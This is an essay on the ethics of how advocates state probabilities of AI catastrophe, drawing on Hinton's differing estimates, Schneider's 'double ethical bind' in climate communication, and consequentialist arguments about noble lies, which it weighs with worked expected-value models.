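# Honesty norms for advocates who communicate probabilities of AI catastrophe

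## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe is and how it can mislead

Many people who work on artificial intelligence think it could cause human extinction or a disaster on that scale, and some of them estimate the probability. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has put it below 0.01%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for some two decades, puts it above 95%. Speakers usually want these estimates to influence voters, companies and governments, but nobody can check them in time to be of use. Speakers therefore have a reason to state a higher number than they believe if they want action, or a lower one if they fear causing panic or looking foolish. Honesty norms are the written or unwritten rules about what these speakers owe their listeners. The central dispute is whether those norms ever permit someone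 to state a probability they do not believe.

### Credence, stated probability and p(doom)

A credence is the probability a person actually assigns to an outcome. One rough way to find it is to ask what odds the person would bet at. A stated probability is the one the person tells others, and it may differ from the credence, which only the speaker can access directly.

People's estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are seldom precise. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI systems on human feedback, has described his figures as best guesses that might be 33% one day and 66% another. Someone whose estimate varies that much can honestly say 50%, but would mislead people by saying 90%, which is well outside that range.

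P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It started as shorthand on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI risk, and spread more widely in 2023. "Doom" has no agreed meaning. Some people mean the death of every human. Others mean an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power but may leave most people alive, or any permanent loss of human control over the future. In 2023 Christiano gave three probabilities that could each reasonably be called his p(doom): 22% for an AI takeover, 20% that most humans die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and 46% that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years.

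Identical numbers can refer to different outcomes. Three of the researchers quoted in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give a figure of 20%. Christiano's figure is for the death of most humans. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, was talking about AI turning out "catastrophic", with no date. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind was answering a question about her own chance of dying from AI before 2100. The figures alone don't show whether the three agree.

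A stated probability can also leave unclear what the speaker assumes other people will do. Suppose two people both say 50%. One thinks catastrophe is 50% likely whatever governments do. The other thinks it is 90% likely if governments carry on as now and 10% likely if they agree to stop, and gives such an agreement a 50% chance. The second person's figure averages two conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities of one event given another, and conceals both. In a footnote, *If Anyone Builds It* objects to single p(doom) figures for this reason. If most experts think the world could prevent disaster but won't, and the public hears that it can't, the numbers could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

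### Why honest forecasting normally pays

Ordinary forecasts can be graded with a proper scoring rule, which gives even selfish forecasters a reason to be honest, because they expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

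Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 5% in an event that everyone will be able to observe, such as snow on a given day. The table gives the penalties for four statements the forecaster could make.

| Stated probability | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it does not | Expected penalty, credence 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.0491 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |
| 20% | 0.6400 | 0.0400 | 0.0700 |
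| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

The last column weights the two penalties by 5% and 95%, the forecaster's own view of the chances. Stating 5% gives the lowest figure. In general, a forecaster who has credence p and states probability q has an expected penalty of (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q equals p, so stating one's actual credence always gives the lowest expected penalty.

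Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, without the squaring, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.095 for saying 5% and only 0.05 for saying zero, so the rule would reward people for rounding away their doubts.

All of this depends on someone eventually grading the forecast. A forecast that AI will "one day" cause extinction can never be graded, because as long as anyone is alive, extinction could still come later. The forecaster therefore faces no penalty whether they say 1%, 5% or 50%. If the forecast is extinction by 2050, people can grade it only if they survive, and the penalty for a stated probability q is then q². That penalty is smallest at q = 0, so the deadline on its own rewards understatement by a forecaster who cares only about the penalties they actually receive.

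Without a penalty for inaccuracy, other motives can determine the probability a speaker states. Suppose a speaker with credence p states probability q, gains b per unit of probability stated from sounding alarming, through donations or support for a bill, and gives weight w to the expected Brier penalty. The speaker does best by choosing the q that minimises w(q − p)² − bq, which is p + b/(2w), up to a maximum of 100%. With a credence of 5%, b at 0.1 and w at 1, that is 10%. If w falls to 0.1, it is 55%, and as w approaches zero it reaches 100%. For a speaker who fears ridicule, b is negative and the stated probability falls below p. This model is crude, since conscience and reputation also restrain people, but it shows how much the penalty helps keep stated probabilities close to what speakers believe.

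Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert prediction, deals with vague forecasters by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. The economist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls this "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the prediction is the death of all humans, although Tetlock and others are working on substitutes. Even if people survive past the deadline, they will learn little about any one speaker. Someone who puts the probability of extinction by 2050 at 5% gives survival a 95% chance, while someone who says 20% gives it an 80% chance. Survival would favour the first speaker by a factor of only about 1.2, which is too little to justify calling the second a liar.

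### How a statement can depart from belief

A researcher might have a credence of 5% that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, but say 20% on the radio because she doubts that 5% would move anyone. She might then say 1% to a sceptical parliamentary committee because she does not want the members to laugh. In both cases she is misreporting, which means stating as one's own a probability that is higher or lower than one's credence.

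An advocate can mislead just as badly with a number she does believe. Suppose she puts the chance of an AI takeover at 15%, including outcomes in which most people survive, and the chance of extinction at 5%. An interviewer asks how likely AI is to wipe us out, and she answers "15%", telling herself that the question was really about p(doom). Listeners come away with three times her actual estimate. People also make this substitution by accident, because "doom" is loosely defined, and an outsider will struggle to tell whether it was deliberate.

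She can also present a worst case as the expected case. Her 5% is an average over different futures. She thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that companies race ahead while governments do nothing, and in that future she puts the chance of extinction at 32%. In all the others she puts it at 2%. (One tenth of 32% plus nine tenths of 2% is 5%.) If she tells an audience that "we face a 32% chance of extinction", she leaves out that this figure applies only if companies race ahead and governments do nothing.

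An advocate can mislead without giving her own estimate by using selective emphasis, which means saying only true things, chosen so that listeners form a belief she does not hold. For example, she might tell an audience that a Nobel laureate has put the risk above 50%, that Yudkowsky puts it above 95%, and that researchers have no proven way to control a system much cleverer than they are. She leaves out LeCun's figure and her own. Most listeners will guess that she puts the risk near 50%, and fact-checking won't catch the problem because each statement is true.

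Finally, she can keep quiet. This usually deceives nobody, since she asserts nothing by declining to give a number, but in some settings silence can mislead. If another panellist says that everyone on the stage thinks the risk is at least 50%, and she doesn't object, the audience will reasonably assume she agrees. If she presents a new AI product for her employer and never mentions the risk, customers may well conclude that she sees none.

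A rule that forbade only false numbers would prohibit what she said on the radio and to the committee, but it would allow everything else, including the cases where listeners are most mistaken about her view.

### Geoffrey Hinton's two numbers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has given two different numbers for the danger from AI and explained why they differ. In an early 2023 interview, before he had given either number, he called it "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity and added, "That's all I'll say" (transcribed in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*).

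The two numbers come from a question-and-answer session that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, put online on 27 June 2024. About 38 minutes in, Hinton says he actually thinks the existential risk is more than 50%. He adds, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less." He says a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know" is "sort of 10 to ...".

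Forecasters distinguish between an independent estimate, which a person reaches from their own reasoning before adjusting for what others think, and an all-things-considered estimate, which also gives weight to others' opinions. The two can differ widely without any dishonesty. Suppose Hinton's independent estimate were 60% and his colleagues' estimates averaged 5%. If he gave his own reasoning 18% of the weight and theirs 82%, his all-things-considered estimate would be about 15%. That is a lot of deference for someone of his standing, but it isn't absurd when equally well-informed people disagree so much.

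Whether Hinton misreported his credence or deferred to other people depends on which number was his credence at the time, and his wording supports both readings. "I actually think" sounds like a report of what he believes, and "I don't say that" sounds like someone holding it back. If so, he understated his credence whenever he gave 10 to 20% as his own view. But his description of the lower range is close to a textbook definition of an all-things-considered estimate. If he would bet at those odds, or tell a government to plan around them, then 10 to 20% is his credence and stating it is honest. Deference seems the more natural reading, partly because a man trying to hide his real opinion would be unlikely to announce it in a recorded session. He can still fairly be faulted for how he labelled the number, because a listener who hears "Hinton says 10 to 20%" will probably take it as his own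 judgement of the evidence, and will not know that it already takes other people's doubts into account.

Those who quote Hinton's answer have mostly repeated only half of it. *If Anyone Builds It* gives only the higher figure, under a line that calls it one of his "personal estimates", and ends the quotation before he explains why he doesn't use it. The compilers evidently knew the recording, because a note on the same page corrects something Hinton says earlier in the video. The word "personal" hints at an independent estimate, but few readers new to the subject would guess from it that Hinton's public figure is 10 to 20%. The omission suits the book's thesis.

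News reports tend to make the opposite mistake, giving only the lower range, and they attach it to different events. TechSpot quoted Hinton in 2025 as giving a 10 to 20% chance that AI systems "will take over", which he called "just a wild guess". The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* gives the same range for human extinction within three decades.

Hinton discussed the question again on the BBC programme *Newsnight* on 9 September 2026, during a public row over p(doom). The presenter raised an Anthropic researcher's claim that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. Harford reports that Hinton thought 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". According to a fuller account on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), Hinton said that an estimate of 1% would be foolish. He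 also said that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or fewer.

His old range of 10 to 20% over three decades comes to about 3.5 to 7% per decade if the risk is evenly spread. So if he was endorsing 10% for extinction within a decade, he had probably grown more worried, even though a figure at the bottom of his old range might suggest he had grown slightly calmer. He did not say whether the new figure was his independent estimate or one that allowed for his colleagues' views.

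The following month Hinton answered Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had dismissed his predictions. According to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), Hinton said he was not predicting anything specific but pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. That argument works equally well with 10%, 20% or 50%, since each is far more than a passenger would accept, but the differences would matter to a government deciding how much to spend on AI safety and how much on preventing the next pandemic.

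## The double ethical bind in climate science communication

Hinton's bus analogy has a precedent in climate science. In *Written Testimony* (2010) to a committee of the US House of Representatives, the Stanford climatologist Stephen Schneider asked who would cross a street with a 10% risk of being hit by a vehicle. He put the chance of "absolutely catastrophic" trouble from climate change at perhaps 10 to 20%, the same range that Hinton later gave for AI. By then Schneider had spent two decades defending a remark about how scientists should talk to the public about such dangers. The dispute over that remark matters for p(doom) because it concerns how far people who sincerely fear a disaster may simplify, omit or exaggerate when they want others to act.

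### The 1989 remark and its shortened versions

*Discover* magazine published the remark in an October 1989 interview. Schneider said that the scientific method commits scientists to telling the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". But he said that scientists are also human beings who want to reduce the risk of a climate disaster, and that this requires public support, which they need media coverage to win. He concluded that scientists "have to offer up scary scenarios", make "simplified, dramatic statements" and say little about any doubts. He called this conflict the "double ethical bind" and said that no formula could solve it. Each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, he said, adding, "I hope that means being both."

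Schneider described something closer to selective emphasis, and did not suggest that anyone state a false probability. Listeners who hear a frightening scenario without the speaker's doubts will still think the speaker is more certain than he is.

In March 1996 the economist Julian Simon made the remark sound much worse by misquoting it in *APS News*, the newsletter of the American Physical Society. An extract at DeSmog shows that Simon complained that some forecasts are "knowingly exaggerated or false" and then immediately quoted Schneider as saying that scientists "should consider stretching the truth", words that Schneider had never used. Simon told the editor of the error after the issue was in print, and the newsletter gave Schneider space to respond. Schneider printed the whole passage and wrote that his critics almost always left out its last line and the phrase "double ethical bind".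 They also ignored the solutions he had published. He said he had meant to express disdain for a sound-bite culture that gives nobody time to cover either all the caveats or all the plausible threats.

The shortened versions kept spreading. The blog ClimateSight compares the original with the version in a *Detroit News* editorial, which omits the closing hope and the promise to tell the whole truth. In the blog post *Google and the quote doctors* (2005), the economist John Quiggin traced another version from writer to writer by matching what they left out. The sociologist Frank Furedi's wording matched Dick Taverne's in the *Guardian*. Taverne had probably taken it from *The Economist*, which had it from Bjørn Lomborg, who at least gave the full text in a footnote. Quiggin pointed out that these critics were doing what they accused Schneider of, cutting the qualifications to make a stronger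 case for a cause they believed in. The compilers who quoted only the first half of Hinton's answer did much the same.

### Whether the full passage permits exaggeration

Restoring the missing lines did not satisfy everyone. In a comment on Quiggin's post, Steve LaBonne, a forensic scientist, objected that hoping to be honest isn't good enough. He wrote that when he testifies in court, he has to explain the limits of his results himself rather than wait for cross-examination to expose them. Several readers of ClimateSight also thought the full quotation was hardly better than the cut one. Their objection has merit, because balancing honesty against effectiveness implies being prepared to give up some of one for the other.

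Schneider's defenders in the same thread gave two different justifications. An astronomer said he wrote papers full of caveats about a disputed measurement of the sun's composition, but would still feel entitled to tell a reporter that the new figures were simply incorrect, because that was his conclusion. The journalist Andrew Brown went further, arguing that people assume anything they know nothing about is fine, so if making a fuss moves them closer to the truth, it is "not just defensible but necessary".

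The astronomer leaves out details but tells the reporter what he believes. Brown's argument could justify saying something stronger than one believes if the listener starts out too complacent. Schneider's 1989 words fit either position, which is a fair criticism of them. His later statements are much closer to the astronomer's position. In 1996 he wrote that he disapproved of the view that ends justify means and had campaigned against it.

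In *Stephen Schneider and the “Double Ethical Bind” of Climate Change Communication*, the climate scientist Judith Curry (2011) argues that the bind is largely self-inflicted, because it arises only when scientists try to influence the public and policy, and not when they discuss their latest findings with a reporter. She overstates this, since even a researcher with no policy in mind has to choose which caveats will fit into a two-minute interview. But she is right that wanting a particular outcome makes the choice harder. People who warn about AI catastrophe usually want a particular outcome, so they can't escape the bind in the way she suggests.

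### Schneider's remedies

Schneider set out his own answer in his online essay "Mediarology", his *APS News* reply and his testimony to Congress, where he said the bind was "not unbridgeable".

Schneider wanted scientists to attach a level of confidence to each conclusion. With Richard Moss, he drafted guidance for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The scale its members eventually agreed on defined "low confidence" as less than a one-in-three chance, "medium" as between one and two in three, and "high" as above two in three. "Very high" meant above 95% and "very low" below 5%. Schneider then read two thousand pages of drafts to check whether authors were using the terms properly. Some had forecast warming of one to five degrees Celsius and marked it "medium confidence" because nobody felt sure of the exact figure.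 Schneider told them that they could have high confidence in the range and still have low confidence in any forecast precise to half a degree. Similarly, someone might be unable to choose between 10% and 40% as the probability of an AI catastrophe but be fairly sure that 0.01% is too low.

One critic compared this way of assigning confidence to "seat-of-the-pants statistics over a good beer". Schneider replied by asking whether scientists would make such estimates less credibly than a treasury minister or the head of a chamber of commerce. He accepted that the estimates were subjective. There are no data on the future, so any probability for it has to rest partly on judgement. He urged scientists to say which of their probabilities were subjective and to explain the scientific basis for each.

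For short interviews he recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. One compared adding greenhouse gases to loading dice. The gases make some outcomes more likely, but no single roll, such as one hot summer, proves that the dice are loaded. He also called climate models "dirty crystal balls" and said the hard choice was how long to keep cleaning the glass before acting on what could be seen inside.

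Schneider wanted fuller accounts to back up the short statement, starting with magazine articles, then detailed websites, then whole books for the few who wanted to check the reasoning. He also asked scientists to separate the odds of an outcome from the question of what to do about it, which depends on values. On Australian television shortly before his death in 2010, he said he would not take "10% risks with planetary life support system" and described this as his personal view. In the same exchange, which Curry reprints, a man in the audience complained that he had never heard an IPCC scientist tell environmentalists to tone down their language. Schneider replied that he had been doing so for 40 years, and that leaving out either the better cases or the worst ones would be irresponsible.

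This is good advice, but it doesn't remove the conflict. By Schneider's own account only a small fraction of the public wants the details, so most people will hear a misleading sound bite and never open the careful book that could correct it. Schneider's "10-20%" shows how hard his standard is to meet. In his testimony he did not define "absolutely catastrophic", give a date or explain where the range came from, and most statements of p(doom) have the same defects. He may have had in mind an IPCC estimate that he cited earlier, of a 5 to 17% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 4.5 °C, but he did not connect the two.

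In extracts that Curry reprints, the communication scholar Chris Russill judged the double ethical bind a valuable practical way to make scientists and journalists aware of the conflicting demands on them. But he called Schneider's approach a "coping strategy for difficult circumstances". He thought Schneider taught scientists to work within the news media's habits, some of which deserved a challenge. Russill also worried that managing uncertainty through expert probabilities would extend scientists' authority into matters that laypeople now judge for themselves. That worry is at least as serious for AI, where many of the experts work for the companies whose products they assess.

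Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton, gave a shorter answer in the first lecture held in Schneider's memory. According to the notes in *Michael Oppenheimer delivers American Geophysical Union's first Stephen Schneider Lecture* (2010), he told scientists that "the truth is bad enough". An advocate who believes there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction could say the same.

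### Understatement and the reverse bind

Speakers can also mislead people into feeling too safe. *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty* (Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer, 2014) discusses the IPCC's Fourth Assessment, published in 2007. The assessment's projected values were incomplete because scientists could not say with any certainty how much the seas would rise if the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica disintegrated. Some readers may have underestimated the danger as a result. Even if nobody lies, leaving out the part of a risk that experts can't quantify will make the total look reassuring.

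Keohane and colleagues propose five principles for such cases: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, transparency about the process, and a statement of how uncertain the conclusions are. They regard some of these as important in themselves and others as means to an end, and they allow scientists to trade off the latter against one another. They place honesty in the first group, calling it "intrinsic to science". This gives Schneider's "balance" a limit that he never spelled out. A speaker may be less precise with an audience that has little time, saying "somewhere between 5 and 20%", but may not dishonestly say 50%.

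In a 2019 post at RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt considered whether scientists might play down the worst cases on purpose. Some research suggests that fear is a poor way to get people working on long-term problems. A scientist who accepted this might make climate change sound milder than she believes it is, to keep people hopeful enough to prevent it. Schmidt called this a "reverse double ethical bind".

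He doubted that it affects many scientists. For that to happen, he wrote, they would have to agree widely that playing down bad news motivates people better, even after accounting for the credibility they would lose if caught. They would also have to be cynically expressing hope they didn't feel, and the truth would have to discourage people. He saw little evidence for any of this.

Schmidt's second condition is too strict. A scientist can feel real hope, talk only about that, and leave her audience more optimistic than she is without any cynicism. Schmidt also doubted the related claim that scientists avoid dramatic conclusions out of professional caution. A fellow scientist disagreed in the comments, writing that colleagues ridicule those who take risky positions and that reports written by consensus drift towards whatever the most people can accept. Those pressures could produce understatement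 even if nobody planned it.

Schmidt's broader point is harder to answer. He thinks trying to manipulate the public's response is mostly pointless, because nobody knows with any certainty what effect their words will have. One adviser might tell a scientist to sound more alarming so that people pay attention, while another, thinking of the same audience, might tell her to sound less alarming so that they don't despair. AI advocates are in the same position, and if they can't tell whether overstating or understating a probability would help, they have little reason to do either.

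### Stephen John's case against sincerity

Most of these writers assume that scientists owe the public honesty but disagree about what it requires. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), however, the Cambridge philosopher Stephen John denies that scientists have any basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent.

His argument starts from how laypeople learn from experts. *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (Figdor, 2023) explains that, on this account, laypeople assume that scientific institutions work well enough that scientists assert only what meets scientific standards, and that claims meeting those standards are worth believing. Neither assumption involves the speaker's private opinion, so a panel member who disagrees with the panel's conclusion can properly announce it as the panel's spokesperson. Conversely,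 a climate scientist who is convinced that things are worse than people fear may be wrong to say so in her role as a scientist if nobody has yet reviewed the evidence.

This is persuasive up to a point, but it doesn't justify misreporting. A spokesperson who privately believes the probability is 30% can read out a panel's estimate of 5% without presenting it as her own view, but she would be misreporting her view if she said "I think it's 5%".

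John's case against honesty is more radical. He imagines a shepherd who sees one wolf near the sheep and shouts that there is a pack. The villagers are wrong about the number of wolves, but they correctly believe that the sheep are in danger, which matters more, and they come running. John calls this "well-leading", the benevolent counterpart of misleading. He thinks climate scientists might do the same by giving spuriously precise figures to people who would treat any admission of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence.

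Although John rejects sincerity as a basic duty, he proposes a ban on what he calls wishful speaking. *Scientific deceit* (John 2018) defines this as making a claim that is not well established by the relevant scientific standards because of the practical benefits that would follow if others believed it, whether or not it is true. His example is an epidemiologist who says a vaccine is safe without sufficient evidence, to keep vaccination rates up. The rule prohibits the most obvious kind of misreporting, in which the researcher believes 5% but says 20% on the radio to get a bill passed. John leaves open, however, whether deceit might sometimes be permissible all things considered.

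Carrie Figdor, a philosopher and former journalist, replies that John can't condemn wishful speaking while excusing the shepherd. Both treat listeners' beliefs as tools, and the shepherd's real purpose is to save the sheep, not to educate the village. Joshua Kelsall also rejects John's position, treating it in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities* as a form of epistemic paternalism, which means managing what people believe for their own good.

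Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, objects that well-leading fails if the speaker admits to it and works only on people who already trust the speaker. If people are suspicious, getting caught makes things worse. Moore compares well-leading to medicine in 1961, when a survey suggested that 90% of doctors would choose not to tell patients about a cancer diagnosis. He grants John's point that outsiders often misread what they see of science, as happened in 2009 when climate scientists' private emails became public. But most people rely on legislators, journalists and campaign groups to check experts, and Moore thinks better intermediaries would help more than concealment. Exaggerated numbers would deceive those intermediaries too, leaving nobody in a position to correct the error.

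John's worry about openness has some basis. *Lying increases trust in science* concludes that openness about good news raises trust in science, while openness about bad news lowers it. As a remedy, it favours improving public understanding of how science works, so that people stop expecting science to be infallible.

Maxime Lepoutre's *Educational Falsehoods* (2025) gives the fullest recent defence of falsehood. It builds on John but adds conditions. The subject must be complex and urgent, the public must know little about it, and other influential speakers must be spreading confusion. The falsehood must also teach people more than it misleads them, judged partly by what matters to them and not by what the speaker wants them to do. Lepoutre's best example is the ozone "hole". The ozone layer over Antarctica had thinned but had no literal hole. The image still helped people grasp that a shield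 against dangerous radiation was failing. Lepoutre also defends scientific panels whose dissenting members keep quiet so that people who mistake any disagreement for bad science will see that the main finding is well supported.

AI risk arguably meets the conditions about complexity, urgency and public ignorance, but an inflated probability would still usually fail the test of adding more understanding than it takes away. Imagining a literal hole in the ozone layer is a mistake about a detail that hardly affects what people should do, whereas people who hear 20% from someone who believes 5% are misled about the quantity they need to compare AI with other dangers. A panel on AI extinction also cannot play down a few outliers in favor of a broad consensus, because well-known researchers disagree as widely as LeCun and Yudkowsky. An advocate could defend saying 20% only by appealing to the lives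 it might save, because it would leave most listeners knowing less about the risk.

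## The consequentialist case for misreporting the probability

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best results. On this view, a lie is bad only because of its effects, so an advocate who believes the probability of AI catastrophe is 5% should say 20% if that would save enough lives. Some moral rules forbid such a lie whatever its results. People who reject those rules still need to know whether the lie would do more good than harm.

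### The argument for a higher number and for a lower one

The argument begins with the number of lives at stake. About eight billion people are alive today, so lowering the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives in expectation, even without counting anyone who might be born later.

The second premise is that honest probabilities don't persuade people to act. A minister with forty problems to deal with will put aside one that has a 95% chance of never happening, and will do so sooner if the expert admits that the 5% is a guess. The third premise is that nobody can check either the forecast or the speaker's credence. An advocate who believes the probability is 5% but says 20% therefore seems to risk very little for a chance of saving millions. If she insists on 5%, she stays honest while other people bear the risk.

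The same reasoning can favor understating the risk if the advocate expects her audience to react differently. Suppose her credence is 60%. She may expect that reporting it would make the minister dismiss her as a crank and make the public panic or decide that nothing can be done. If she says 10%, they may stay calm enough to fund safety research. The hypothetical researcher who gave radio listeners one number and a parliamentary committee another was following both arguments, and anyone who heard both numbers could discover the deception.

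### Plato, Sidgwick and esoteric morality

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates proposes raising ordinary people to believe that everyone is born from the earth into a gold, silver or bronze class, and that living justly means doing what suits one's class. The rulers would know that this "noble lie" was a myth.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick examined such lies more carefully in *Methods of Ethics*. He was a utilitarian, a consequentialist who judges results by how much happiness they produce. In one of his examples, a voter lies when asked how he voted in a secret ballot. The lie misleads someone who ought not to know, and if people stop believing such answers, ballots become more secret. A utilitarian could therefore announce this exception to the rule against lying and want everyone to adopt it.

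An advocate can't defend an inflated p(doom) in that way, because if everyone distrusted stated probabilities, stating them would be useless. She needs an exception that works only while few people use it and the public doesn't know about it. Sidgwick thought such exceptions were possible. He argued that an act might be right if done in secret and wrong if done openly, and that utilitarians should keep this doctrine fairly secret too. Philosophers call this esoteric morality. In *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, Cholbi (2020) defines an esoteric theory as one that, if true, itself gives some people sufficient reason not to embrace it.

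Sidgwick also explained why the exception would seldom apply. The liar has to believe that others in her position won't do the same. In a society of enlightened utilitarians she would have no grounds for believing this, since they would all reason as she does. Real societies aren't like that, but he still thought that a conscientious person could "very rarely" be sure enough that others wouldn't follow her. The condition is harder to meet for AI advocates who work closely with like-minded people, because the more convincing an advocate finds the argument for lying, the more she should expect her colleagues to find it convincing too.

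The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). They argue that any coherent consequentialism must accept some esoteric morality. In one example, a general quietly spares a deserter who has two small children. Discipline would suffer if the army found out, but only one or two trusted people know. They even accept that a surgeon would be right to kill one patient for organs that would save four others, if she could be certain nobody would ever know.

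Another of their examples resembles the argument for reporting a lower number. They suppose that well-off people ought to give the poor everything they can spare. Saying so in public might make people cynical about morality, whereas asking for 10% of their income might raise more money. But a recommended donation is not a report of fact, and the person recommending it can explain the reasoning to anyone who asks. Singer said in a 2023 interview on The Joe Walker Podcast that if a listener asked why 10% and not 20%, he would admit that the figure was chosen for general acceptance and that giving more would be better. An advocate who says 20% on air but believes 5% can't explain her figure that way without exposing the lie.

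De Lazari-Radek and Singer extend their argument to rule consequentialists such as Brad Hooker, who thinks people should follow the rules whose general acceptance would do the most good. Hooker condemns esoteric morality, but he lets people break the rules to prevent a disaster, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that preventing one may sometimes require a secret lie. Human extinction is a disaster, but to use Hooker's exception, the advocate would have to show that lying makes extinction less likely.

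### What exposure does to the calculation

Suppose an exaggeration raises the chance of a good policy by 4 percentage points if nobody detects it, and lowers that chance by 10 points if somebody exposes it. These figures are invented, and experiments would be needed to measure how much trust people withdraw. If e is the probability of exposure, the expected change in points is 4(1 − e) − 10e, or 4 − 14e.

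At a 30% chance of exposure, the expected change is −0.2 points, so the lie makes the policy slightly less likely. At 20%, the expected change is +1.2 points. It is zero at about 29%.

Even with human survival at stake, a small chance of success isn't enough to justify the lie. Larger stakes multiply the gain and the loss alike, so they can't turn a lie that hurts the policy into one that helps it. If the policy would save a million lives, the lie saves 12,000 in expectation when the chance of exposure is 20% and loses 2,000 when it is 30%. If the policy would save a billion, the figures are 12 million saved and 2 million lost.

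The stakes can matter for other objections to lying. The advocate might lose her job, or she might think that lying is wrong in itself and give that wrong a fixed weight. If the lie helps on balance, large enough stakes will outweigh either objection. So "billions of lives are at stake" is a reply to the objection that lying is wrong, but not to the objection that it will backfire.

Exposure is also more likely than the third premise suggests, because an advocate may have told friends what she believes, written it in an email or placed a bet on it. Campaigns about AI also last a long time, and with a 5% chance of exposure each year, the total chance passes the break-even point in the seventh year. If the policy still needs public support then, the lie can be expected to do more harm than good.

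History is little help in estimating these chances. In the interview, partly reprinted in the economist Bryan Caplan's *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, the host Joe Walker asked Singer for a noble lie that had worked. Singer couldn't think of one on the spot, though he felt sure they existed. The example he did think of had failed. He believed that some of George W. Bush's advisers had known that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and had hoped to build a democracy there. Walker had already suggested that the known cases look so bad because successful noble lies stay hidden. That is a fair point, but it also means that nobody can show that noble lies have a good record.

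### Costs the liar leaves out

The calculation so far includes only the effect of exposure on one advocate's own campaign. When people catch one AI researcher exaggerating, they may also stop believing others who have been honest. If this wider distrust loses the policy another 5 points, the expected gain at a 20% chance of exposure falls from 1.2 points to 0.2.

An exaggeration that nobody detects can also do harm. Suppose a worldwide halt to AI development would do more good than harm only if the probability of extinction is above 10%. An advocate who believes 5% and wins the halt by saying 20% has brought about a policy she should oppose by her own estimate. If the halt would do more good than harm even at 5%, she can argue for it honestly. Her only excuse for lying is then that the honest argument would persuade too few people, and she should at least try it before deciding that.

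An advocate who misreports her probability also can't control what else people do with the number. If she overstates it as 20%, a student may give up medicine to work on AI safety, and a government may move money away from other dangers. An understatement can lead people to put too little work and money into AI safety.

The advocate who estimates these harms is also the one who wants to lie. If she puts the chance of exposure at 20% when it is 30%, she will expect a net benefit from a lie that does net harm. Sidgwick observed that when a profession relaxes a moral rule for itself, it usually does so for its members' convenience, not the public good. De Lazari-Radek and Singer make a similar point about colonial officials, who could discuss their policies with each other but not with the people they ruled, and so tended to persuade themselves that whatever suited the empire was best. An advocate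 who lies to the public has the same problem, because she can't ask her listeners whether 5% would have been enough to persuade them.

For reasons like these, de Lazari-Radek and Singer think consequentialists should usually be open. They add that most people would prefer not to be deceived, especially by those in positions of trust, and that a utilitarian who cares about satisfying preferences must count this preference even if the deceived never find out. Their defence of secrecy therefore supports misreporting p(doom) much less than its title suggests.

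### Many advocates, each judging alone

Many people could exaggerate the risk from AI, and each could do so without consulting the others. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why this is dangerous even if everyone means well. In their model, several people each estimate the value of an action that any one of them could take. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error, and a person acts if their own estimate is above zero.

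Suppose the true value is −1, so the action is harmful, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would mistakenly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. The harm comes from leaving the decision to whoever has the most optimistic estimate of the action's value, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased. Here, that person is the advocate most convinced that exaggerating will help.

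Exaggeration can also hurt the group when each advocate is right that exaggerating alone would help. Suppose ten advocates exaggerate, each with a 5% chance of exposure. Each alone would expect to add 3.3 points to the policy's chances, but together they have a 40% chance that at least one of them is exposed. If any exposure lowers the policy's chances by 10 points, and ten undetected exaggerations frighten the public no more than one does, the ten advocates together lower the policy's chances by an expected 1.6 points.

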